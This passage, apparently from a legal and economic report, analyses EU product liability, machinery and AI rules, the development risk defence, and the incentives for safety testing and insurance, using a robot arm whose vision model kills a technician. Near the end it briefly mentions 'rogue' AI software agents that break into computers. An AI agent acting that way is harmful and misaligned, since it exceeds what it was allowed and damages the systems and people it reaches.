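The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. The manufacturer of the palletising arm would reply that nothing malfunctioned, because the arm correctly picked up an object that the model had labelled "carton". That reply depends on treating the arm and the model as separate things. The worker was beside a single machine that was supposed to stop for people, and an onlooker would have no doubt that it had gone wrong. However, the recitals refer to circumstances in which a defect is "undisputed", so a manufacturer could try to defeat the presumption by disputing the defect. Jones Day reads Sweden's draft law as allowing the presumption even when the malfunction is in dispute.

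Causation is easier to establish, because the court presumes it once the family has proved a defect, provided the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If the defect is a failure to detect people, being struck by the arm is the typical result.

Under a further rule, if technical or scientific complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the family has to show only that the product is likely to be defective, or that the defect is a likely cause of the death. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the family would not have to explain how the model works to show why proof is difficult. The rule helps most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of certainty. It may add little where "more likely than not" is already enough, because the family must still show that a defect is likely.

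Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, so ordinary difficulty might be enough there. According to Jones Day, Sweden regards the presumptions as a reversal of the burden of proof in practice. The recitals state that the directive was meant to avoid such a reversal, and it generally forbids national laws that are stricter or more lenient than its own rules. The Court of Justice may eventually have to rule on the differences between the national laws and the directive.

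In the palletising example, engineers found the gap in the training pictures, so the family could probably prove the defect without this rule. The rule would matter much more if experts disagreed about why the model had failed. A New York court dismissed criminal charges over the chewing-gum factory explosion when nobody could identify what had set off the dust, but under the directive a family in that position could still win damages.

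### Machinery and AI rules as proof of a defect

The presumption about mandatory safety requirements lets claimants rely on other EU laws. EU machinery law requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts or to fit guards or protective devices. A family could argue that one camera with a known miss rate was not an adequate protective device. If the court agreed, it would presume that the line was defective, and the family would not need an expert to explain the model's weights.

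The Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the machinery directive on 20 January 2027 and adds rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and the machine must be correctable at any time. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. An independent body must assess safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning.

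The first of these requirements would not help the technician's family, because the arm was doing its defined task in its usual space when it killed. The recording requirement could help them more, because under the directive's recitals a court should presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. But it is unclear whether a model with frozen weights counts as self-evolving. The term most naturally describes a machine that changes after the sale, although a broader reading would include any behaviour that came from training.

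The EU's AI Act contains more detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including rules on the quality of training data. A training set with almost no pictures of crouching people might well breach them, and the family could use the breach to obtain the presumption. In 2026, however, lawmakers postponed these requirements for AI in products such as machinery until at least August 2028, so they cannot support the presumption before then.

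The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people who sue for negligence, for instance by letting a court presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The product liability directive has its own presumptions, so the withdrawal matters mainly for claims against companies that use AI but don't make it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for the proposal back, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems would not help in the case of an accident in 2027.

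### Time limits and the social insurer

The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, of the death, the defect and a company that is liable. Its claim also lapses ten years after the machine reached the market, unless it has already sued. If a robot arm sold in March 2027 killed someone in January 2037, the family would have about two months. The 25-year limit for injuries that take a long time to appear would not apply to a crushing. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, and under the recitals continuous learning can count as one. A manufacturer might avoid this by describing the expected learning in its original risk assessment, since a change foreseen there does not meet the usual definition of a substantial modification.

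By the time a family sues, it will usually have received benefits from a public or industry insurer. The directive allows claims by anyone who has taken over the injured person's rights under national law, and in many countries that includes the insurer. In Germany, the employers' accident insurance fund pays a pension to a dead worker's spouse and children. The family's right to recover the same losses from a third party passes to the fund automatically, up to the amount of its benefits.

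Suppose the technician's family loses €800,000 in financial support and the German fund's pensions are worth €500,000. The fund can claim €500,000 from the manufacturer, and the family the remaining €300,000. The family's insurance does not reduce what the manufacturer owes, and the family does not recover the same loss twice. The family also keeps its claim for bereavement, because the fund pays no equivalent benefit. If the technician had been 20% to blame, German law would normally reduce the two claims to €400,000 and €240,000.

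The insurer may be a more important claimant than the bereaved family, who might not want to spend years arguing about a neural network. A fund that insures thousands of warehouses has lawyers and engineers, and may have seen the same model of robot arm in other accident reports.

It is harder to say how the employer's share of the blame affects what the manufacturer owes. When German law protects an employer from being sued, German courts have long reduced the liability of other wrongdoers by the employer's share, because those wrongdoers could not recover it from the employer. If the warehouse company was 40% responsible, the manufacturer would then pay €480,000 of the €800,000. Under the directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, but national rules on contribution are unaffected. These two provisions are hard to reconcile when the third party is a protected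 employer, and how they are reconciled could decide whether European families lose the employer's share, as Michigan families do.

### The development risk defence

The 2024 directive keeps the development risk defence for defects that nobody could yet have discovered. The defence was one of the main disputes when governments negotiated the 1985 directive. The Commission originally wanted manufacturers to pay even for undiscoverable defects, with the drug thalidomide as a recent example of the harm they could do. Industry replied that nobody could price or insure an unknown risk. The governments compromised by including the defence and letting each country remove it.

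The Commission later took Britain to the Court of Justice over how it had worded the defence. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depends on whether a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered the defect", which the Commission thought would excuse an ordinary, reasonably careful company. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) the court held that the test is objective and depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was usual in its industry. The Commission lost because it could not show that British courts would interpret the Act differently.

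The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated accessibility with research that an academic in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a local journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to know about. Machine-learning researchers now post most of their results online in English, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that experiments like those of Zhang and colleagues were inaccessible. A rival company's private test results are different, because a manufacturer could not have found them in published work. The recitals of the 2024 directive adopt the court's objective test.

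Courts have disagreed on whether the defence covers a known type of defect that nobody can find in a particular item. In *A v National Blood Authority*, the English case on infected blood, the judge held that it does not, because a producer that knows some of its products are dangerous supplies them at its own risk. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 1995, after a mineral-water bottle with a hairline crack exploded. But in 1999 a Dutch court accepted the defence in a case about blood infected with HIV, because the available tests could not have detected the virus in that donation.

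A vision model does not quite fit either type of case. Some bags of blood were infected and others were not, whereas every copy of a frozen model has the same weakness, which appears only in certain situations. The family would argue that the defence fails because everyone knows such models miss people, so the risk was known. The manufacturer would compare the error to a particular side effect of a drug, which may not be discoverable until somebody suffers it, even though everyone knows that drugs have side effects.

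The family has the better argument in the case of the palletising arm. The knowledge that a model sometimes misses people is fairly specific, and it suggests putting up a fence, which works whatever the model gets wrong. Even if a court accepted the comparison with drugs, the manufacturer would probably lose, because ten tests with a crouching dummy would very likely have exposed the error. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, so it makes no difference that nobody had thought of the test.

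The comparison with drugs would matter for a more unusual error. Suppose a model detects people in every posture but fails when a certain pattern of reflective tape appears under a certain kind of lamp. Practical tests would be unlikely to find that combination. A court that followed the English judge might still refuse the defence because the general risk was known, while one that followed the Dutch court might allow it.

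Some American courts have gone further and judged products with hindsight. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court held asbestos companies liable for failing to warn of dangers even if nobody could have known of them at the time. Two years later, the same court largely limited that ruling to the circumstances of the case, and most states now require a warning only about risks that were known or knowable.

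### Fixed models and models that keep learning

Under the 1985 rules, courts judged a product as it was when the manufacturer put it into circulation. The manufacturer could also escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen later. The new directive changes both rules for products that remain within the manufacturer's control, including any whose software it can still update.

The development risk defence now refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer might read "or" as letting it choose the earlier date. The recitals do not settle the point, because one mentions only the period of control and another repeats both alternatives. Germany's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), is clearer. Under it, courts use the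 date when the product left the manufacturer's control, or the date of the accident if the manufacturer still had control then. The same date determines what safety people were entitled to expect.

A manufacturer also cannot defend itself by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was software within its control or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. According to the recitals, this covers machine-learning algorithms. If courts elsewhere choose the date as Germany does, the results for the palletising arm would be roughly as follows.

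| Type of arm | Date for judging what was discoverable | Can the manufacturer plead that the defect arose later? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, no updates possible | Sale | Yes, but the error was already in the weights |
| Fixed model that the manufacturer can update | Accident | Not if the cause was its software or a missing safety update |
| Model that keeps learning and that the manufacturer can update | Accident | Not if the cause was what the software learned |
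| Model that keeps learning, no updates possible | Probably sale | Possibly, but the ability to learn dangerous behaviour existed at the sale |

Suppose the arm has a fixed model and reaches the market in February 2027. In 2029 researchers publish the first evidence of a previously undiscoverable error, and in 2031 that error kills a technician. If the manufacturer had no way of updating the arm, it could argue that the error was undiscoverable in 2027, and this defence might succeed. If it could have sent an update at any time, the 2029 evidence would probably defeat the defence. The directive does not require manufacturers to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have provided one and did not may have to pay for the resulting harm. It is not liable for the lack of an update if it supplied one that the warehouse company failed to install.

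Now suppose the model keeps learning from the loads the arm lifts. When the arm is sold, the model detects 98% of crouching people. The warehouse then starts handling packs wrapped in grey plastic, which look similar to the technicians' grey jackets, and after six months the model detects only 70% of crouching people. The manufacturer could have argued under the 1985 rules that the arm was safe when it left the factory, but it cannot use that argument under the 2024 directive if it still controls the software.

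The last row of the table is the least certain. If an arm with no connection to its manufacturer learned entirely by itself, the manufacturer would say that it had given up control. The family could answer that the arm was defective from the beginning because it could learn something dangerous without any limit or check. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the family's argument.

Proof is more difficult when a model keeps learning, because the weights from the day of the accident may no longer exist, and without them an expert cannot test how the model would have responded to the crucial picture. A manufacturer that kept no copy has nothing to disclose, so it has not necessarily disobeyed a disclosure order. But if machinery law required it to keep records of the model's decisions and they are missing, a court could presume a defect. Otherwise the family could rely on the rule about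 excessive difficulty, which fits this situation better than it fits a model whose weights are fixed.

### National laws in December 2026

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and many were going to be late. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 countries. Another twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany passed its law in October and that it applies from 9 December. Other countries may have finished during the autumn. Austria had published a draft but had not sent a government bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), an entrepreneur's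 blog.

If Austria is late in writing the directive into national law, an Austrian family may have to rely on the old law even for an arm sold after the deadline, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret the old law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive. If this is not enough, the family might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

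The directive lets countries keep existing restrictions on the development risk defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December. Finland's draft still disallows the defence entirely. Luxembourg also excluded it under the 1985 directive, but had published no new draft by August. Most other restrictions concern particular products. Hungary limits the defence for medicines and Germany for genetically engineered products. Under the old rules, France excluded it for products derived from the human body and Spain for food and medicines, but none of these four countries' exceptions covers robots.

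Countries can also place new restrictions on the defence for specific categories of products if the restrictions are proportionate and in the public interest. A government could therefore remove the defence for machines whose safety depends on a learned model, after notifying the Commission and waiting up to six months for its opinion. No country appears to have proposed this.

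## How the legal tests change spending on safety engineering

How thoroughly a company tests a robot arm depends partly on what an accident would cost the company. The development risk defence, for example, gives a manufacturer less reason to pay for research that might reveal unknown errors.

### Paying to find a hidden fault

Most economic models of accidents assume that a company knows how dangerous its product is and only has to choose its precautions. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether the company would pay to find out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his answer: strict liability leads companies to buy as much information as is best for society. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court considers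 the company's decision to investigate or only its precautions.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a manufacturer's new arm has a hidden fault, which would cause €10 million of harm. A test costs €300,000 and always finds the fault, and a fix costs €1 million. Testing, and fixing the arm if necessary, costs on average

€0.3 million + 10% × €1 million = €0.4 million

and without the test the expected harm is

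10% × €10 million = €1 million

so society gains €0.6 million on average if the manufacturer tests. The manufacturer's own calculation depends on the legal rule.

| Rule | Manufacturer's expected cost without testing | With testing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | €1 million | €0.4 million | Test |
| Liability only for known risks | Nothing | €0.4 million | Don't test |
| Negligence with a duty to investigate | €1 million | €0.4 million | Test |
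| Strict liability with a development risk defence, where the test uses accessible methods | €1 million | €0.4 million | Test |
| Strict liability with a development risk defence, where the test needs new research | Nothing | €0.4 million | Don't test |

Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for the test, the fix and any harm, so its costs are the same as society's.

A manufacturer that is liable only for risks it knows about saves money by not knowing. It would refuse even a free test, because a bad result would force it to spend €1 million on a fix. Some criminal offences come close to this rule, including the American offence that requires a wilful breach and, since *Rose*, manslaughter by an individual in England. A British manufacturer and its engineer can therefore have opposite interests, because the company needs the test result to avoid paying damages, while the engineer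 may be safer from prosecution without it.

Under negligence with a duty to investigate, the manufacturer's decision to test depends on the chance, p, that a court would blame it for not testing. Its expected cost without testing is p × €1 million, so testing is cheaper only if p is above 40%. If the worker's family cannot show what the test would have found, p might well be lower than that.

A negligence rule can also lead to too much testing, as Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued in a separate article. If the test in the example instead cost €600,000 and the fix prevented only half the harm, testing and fixing would cost society €1.2 million on average, including the remaining harm, compared with €1 million without the test. But if courts held companies liable only when they had not made the fix, the manufacturer would pay €0.7 million with the test and €1 million without it. It would therefore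 test, because making the fix would free it from liability for the remaining harm, which the victims would bear.

When known methods would find the fault, the development risk defence fails, as it probably would in the palletising example, so it does not weaken the manufacturer's incentive to spend on safety. If finding the fault would take new research, the manufacturer can avoid liability without doing that research. The English ruling on infected blood would restore its reason to do the research, because the judge refused the defence for any known type of risk. Germany's rule for products that the manufacturer can still update has a weaker effect, because it gives the manufacturer a reason to follow other people's research but not to do its own.

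These figures assume that the manufacturer pays for all the harm. If it expects to pay less than 40%, it saves money by not testing, even under strict liability. An American employer can often expect to pay less than that, since workers' compensation covers only about a fifth of the financial cost of work injuries. A fifth of the expected harm is €0.2 million, half the cost of testing and fixing.

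Insurance can weaken the incentive too. Bajtelsmit and Thistle modelled companies that dislike risk and can buy full cover at a fair price. A company that investigates may learn that it has an expensive problem, while one that stays ignorant can insure against that uncertainty. They found that even free information could leave a company worse off. In the example above, the saving is large enough that most insured manufacturers would probably still test, provided their insurer charged them less for doing so.

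### Distorted incentives

An engineer who warns a manager in writing that the camera may miss crouching people also creates evidence of what the company knew, so the company might decide to write less down. In *Holbrook*, even a safety wall became evidence that the danger was foreseen. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) notes that lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the change may suggest that the original was defective.

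Avoiding written safety records is usually a mistake where the law includes a duty to investigate, because a company without records cannot easily prove that it looked for hazards. Under strict liability, the worker's family does not have to prove what anybody knew, although a damaging email could still matter in a criminal trial or a claim for punitive damages.

Lawmakers can also protect people who report problems. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a confidential NASA scheme usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 officials from the White House's AI task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least a year so that AI companies would report cyber incidents. A month earlier, the task force had threatened companies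 that failed to report. The new advice concerns regulatory liability for cyber incidents, so it would not protect a warehouse company that reported a near miss. A similar protection for near misses would be sensible if it covered only the report and left families free to prove the same facts with other evidence.

A company may also spend money on paperwork instead of safety, because a judge can read a policy more easily than a model's weights. Suppose that €50,000 spent on policies and signed checklists would persuade courts to excuse the manufacturer of an untested arm in 70% of cases. The manufacturer would then expect to pay €50,000 plus 30% of €1 million, or €350,000, which is less than testing costs, and the arm would be no safer. Monroy reasonably advises companies to document their risk controls, but a document does not prove that a control works.

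However, written safety policies can hurt a company's legal position. Ajin's lockout procedure did, because the company knew that its supervisors did not enforce it. Australian directors must verify that people use the company's safety processes. Under strict liability, written policies do not reduce the damages at all.

A company can also cheaply substitute a line in the manual for safety engineering, telling the operator to watch the arm at all times. If the arm kills someone, prosecutors may charge the operator, as they did in Tempe, and the company has less reason to improve the design. Such an instruction protects the company best in criminal law. British judges largely disregard an employee's carelessness when they assess the employer, and the EU's directive treats a user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable. ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine risk, requires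 designers to try to remove a hazard first, then guard against it, and use instructions only for the remaining risk. A victim's family could cite that order against a company that skipped the first two steps.

These rules have little effect on a company that could not pay the damages. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If the developer is worth €3 million, a €10 million fault can cost it only €3 million, so its expected liability is €0.3 million and it does not test. Testing would save it money only if it were worth more than €4 million. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) compares liability with regulation and corrective taxes, either of which can apply before anyone is hurt. Joint liability is another remedy. A European family can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which therefore has a reason to check the developer's tests before buying the model. But a large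 company can also protect itself by refusing to do business with small ones, as happened with medical implants.

### Evidence on deaths and innovation

Workers' compensation provides some of the best-known evidence that making employers pay saves lives. Insurers raise many larger employers' premiums after accidents, so more generous benefits make each injury more expensive for those employers. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on deaths at work, and estimated that fatality rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. The employers' response seems to have outweighed any tendency of better benefits to make workers less careful.

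That estimate uses one year of survey data, and places with generous benefits may have differed in other ways. It also mostly concerns familiar dangers, for which an employer knows what to buy. Rare errors in a learned model are harder to address. On the figures used for Britain, the palletising arm would cause 0.1 deaths per warehouse in ten years, so about 90% of warehouses would have no death in that time. An insurer that looked only at past claims would charge those warehouses as if the arm were safe.

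Higher premiums can also encourage employers to disguise risk. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) used OSHA's accident investigations to measure the risk of dying during tasks outside an employee's normal duties. When lawmakers raised benefits, which made insurance more expensive, the extra pay workers received for bearing this risk increased. Makowsky and Bacon interpret this as evidence that firms were classifying dangerous jobs as safer ones. The man who died at the Ottogi SF plant in South Korea was a forklift driver checking a robot. Nothing suggests that anyone had misclassified him to save money, but a premium based on his job title would not have reflected what he was doing.

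The evidence on inspections is stronger because California's regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. In 2012 Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared these with similar workplaces that were not chosen and found that inspection reduced injuries by 9.4%. In 2020 Johnson found that one OSHA press release about a large fine improved compliance among similar firms nearby by as much as 210 inspections would have. By contrast, South Korea's threat of prison for chief executives produced no clear fall in deaths at larger sites. Inspectors would be good at spotting the missing fence on the palletising line but unlikely to notice that the training pictures included no crouching people.

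Opponents of strict liability worry that it discourages new products, including safer ones. The clearest evidence comes from the medical implant industry. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer for the implants. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants, and large suppliers began to leave the whole implant market.

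Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that lost supplies, not just lost demand, caused much of the decline. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

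A company that sells a general-purpose vision model to many industries is in a similar position to DuPont. Robots might provide a tiny share of its revenue, and the company could be the only defendant worth suing if a small integrator went bankrupt. It might decide not to sell to robot makers. The palletising developer could not leave the market so easily, because detecting people near robots is its business. It also helped to design the safety system, so an exemption like the one from 1998 would not suit it. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost implants at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not weigh this against any injuries that the lawsuits prevented.

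Lawsuits against the manufacturers seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Litigation lasted about seven years on average, and during it defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category concerned. Their other products did not suffer, their patenting did not slow, and new applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones.

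This is good evidence that being sued can make a manufacturer improve its designs, but it comes from mass litigation with many injured patients. A single robot death puts far less pressure on a company. Galasso and Luo also found that the likelihood of litigation depended on whether regulators published reports of accidents and malfunctions, which gives victims good reason to want disclosure and companies some reason to fear it.

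Older studies that Galasso and Luo review do not suggest that liability generally stops innovation. Large American firms that spent more on liability insurance in the 1980s also tended to spend more on research. When states reduced doctors' liability, medical device patenting fell, perhaps because doctors had less reason to pay for safer equipment.

### Robot standards and engineering choices

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition. It covers cyberattacks that could make a robot dangerous and includes rules on people and robots sharing a space, which used to be in a separate document. It uses the term collaborative "applications" instead of collaborative "robots" because an arm that is safe while moving sponges would not be safe while holding a knife.

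ISO 10218 also sets out more explicitly how reliable a robot's safety functions must be. These are the parts of the control system that protect people, for example by stopping the arm when someone breaks a light beam. Engineers rate them from level a to level e. Level d, which is common for robots, requires less than a one in a million chance of a dangerous failure per hour. In the palletising example, technicians approach the arm 20 times in an eight-hour day and the model misses one person in 1,000, so it fails 0.0025 times per hour, which is 2,500 times the limit. The comparison is rough, because the ratings were designed mainly for faulty components, and no component failed when the model labelled the technician "carton". The standard does not specify how varied a model's training pictures must be, so a company cannot prove that its model is adequate just by citing the standard.

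The safest solution is usually a safety function that does not depend on learning. The model can choose which carton to lift, while a light curtain or laser scanner with a conventional controller controls the arm's power. The light curtain in the British example cost £60,000 over ten years, far less than the €0.4 million for testing and fixing. A manufacturer therefore has good reason to fit one under strict liability, or under negligence with a duty to investigate, but little reason if it is liable only for known risks and nobody has reported a miss.

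Logging costs little, but a log of the model's labels alone cannot reveal a mistake, because "carton" looks the same whether or not it is correct. The log should also record a second sensor. If a laser scanner detects movement beside the pallet while the model reports only cartons, an engineer knows which picture to check. A company liable only for known risks might prefer not to have such a log. The EU's presumption of defect when a required log is missing encourages companies to keep one.

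Near misses can provide a warning before anyone dies. If one such incident in 500 is fatal, as in the British example, the first has a 0.2% chance of killing someone. But technicians can't report near misses they don't notice, and they may not report the others if they expect to be blamed or lectured about slowing the line. The Australian duty on directors and the Korean duty on chief executives give companies a reason to collect these reports and act on them.

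A manufacturer that collects reports from its customers could learn faster than any one of them, because a single warehouse has a miss about every 50 working days, while 1,000 warehouses together have about 20 a day. The British duty to update safety information and the EU's rule on missing software updates both give the manufacturer a reason to collect these reports.

A manufacturer can also collect this information before anyone depends on the model. It could install its first 100 arms behind light curtains and record what the model would have done each time someone approached. With 20 approaches a day at each site, it would take 15 working days to record the 30,000 realistic approaches needed to rule out a miss rate above one in 10,000. If the model missed one person in 1,000, about 30 misses should appear.

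Even if no misses appeared, removing the light curtains might break British law. At one miss in 10,000, the risk over ten years would be valued at £20,000, a third of the cost of a light curtain. A court might not consider a cost three times the benefit grossly disproportionate when someone's life is at stake.

### Negligence, strict liability and compulsory insurance

The American debate about AI liability in 2026 was mostly about software agents that break into computers, but the main arguments also apply to robots. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might be too weak, and that few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be or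 who pays when both a developer and a user influenced what a model did.

Dickinson adds that lawmakers cannot gather all the scattered, changing information they would need to regulate such technology well, and that agencies are slow to revise their rules. This is a good argument against writing a particular vision test into a statute, since a better one might appear a year later. Under negligence, a court can expect companies to use the better test as soon as is reasonable.

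In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is still adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Suppose 100,000 warehouses each have a robotic arm that technicians approach 5,000 times a year, and the arm fails to detect a person once in every 100,000 approaches. If one failure in 500 is fatal, about ten technicians die each year. At each warehouse, a light curtain would cost 30 times the expected harm it would prevent, so a court might well find that nobody was negligent. The families would then receive workers' compensation but no damages for negligence.

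*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes the general point that negligence makes other people bear the risks that are not worth removing, which leads to too much risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, had analysed how strict liability affects both the amount of a risky activity and the care people take. If manufacturers had to pay for the ten deaths, at £2 million each, the cost would be £200 per arm per year, before legal and insurance expenses. Some warehouses might then choose a different machine, but £200 is unlikely to stop many from buying the arm.

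Negligence may also cover more errors than its critics expect. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that invent court cases. In their mathematical model, a long run of correct text can suddenly give way to a false citation, at a point they could calculate. They conclude that these fabrications are a foreseeable engineering risk. Their model is far simpler than a real AI system and does not involve robots, but their argument resembles that of the technician's family. Once engineers understand why a type of model fails, a company cannot easily call the next failure unforeseeable.

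Supporters of strict liability also draw on existing law. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) would apply the old American rule of strict liability for activities such as blasting, because advanced AI poses risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. The palletising arm probably would not qualify, since a light curtain makes it fairly safe. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that it would shift risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit from AI.

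The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. In an earlier article, Weil suggested punitive damages for accidents that could have become catastrophes, because no company could afford to pay for the catastrophe itself. That reasoning applies less to a robot arm, which can kill only the few people within its reach.

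Strict liability still fails if the developer cannot pay the damages, which is the main argument for compulsory insurance. Suppose the developer worth €3 million had to carry €10 million of cover. A fair premium would be about €1 million if the developer had not tested its model, and close to nothing once it had tested the model and fixed any fault. The developer would save money by testing, provided the insurer could check the result. British employers must already insure against claims by injured workers, but developers have no equivalent duty.

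Insurers may not want this business. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. These exclusions should not apply to the palletising model, which only labels objects, but it is less clear whether they apply to a robot whose movements come from a generative model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a strong market for AI insurance. If governments made insurance compulsory while insurers refused to sell it, small developers would have to leave the market, even if their products were safe.

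Dattani (2026) suggests in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the leading AI companies form a mutual insurer to enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Pooled research would be particularly useful for errors that existing tests cannot find, since the development risk defence gives individual manufacturers little reason to look for them.

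Germany already has something similar for workplaces. Its employers' accident insurance funds use contributions from employers to write safety rules, inspect workplaces and pay for research. The funds also pay the pensions when a worker dies, so preventing deaths saves them money. But they cover employers, and the developer that decides which pictures to collect may be in another country and pay them nothing.
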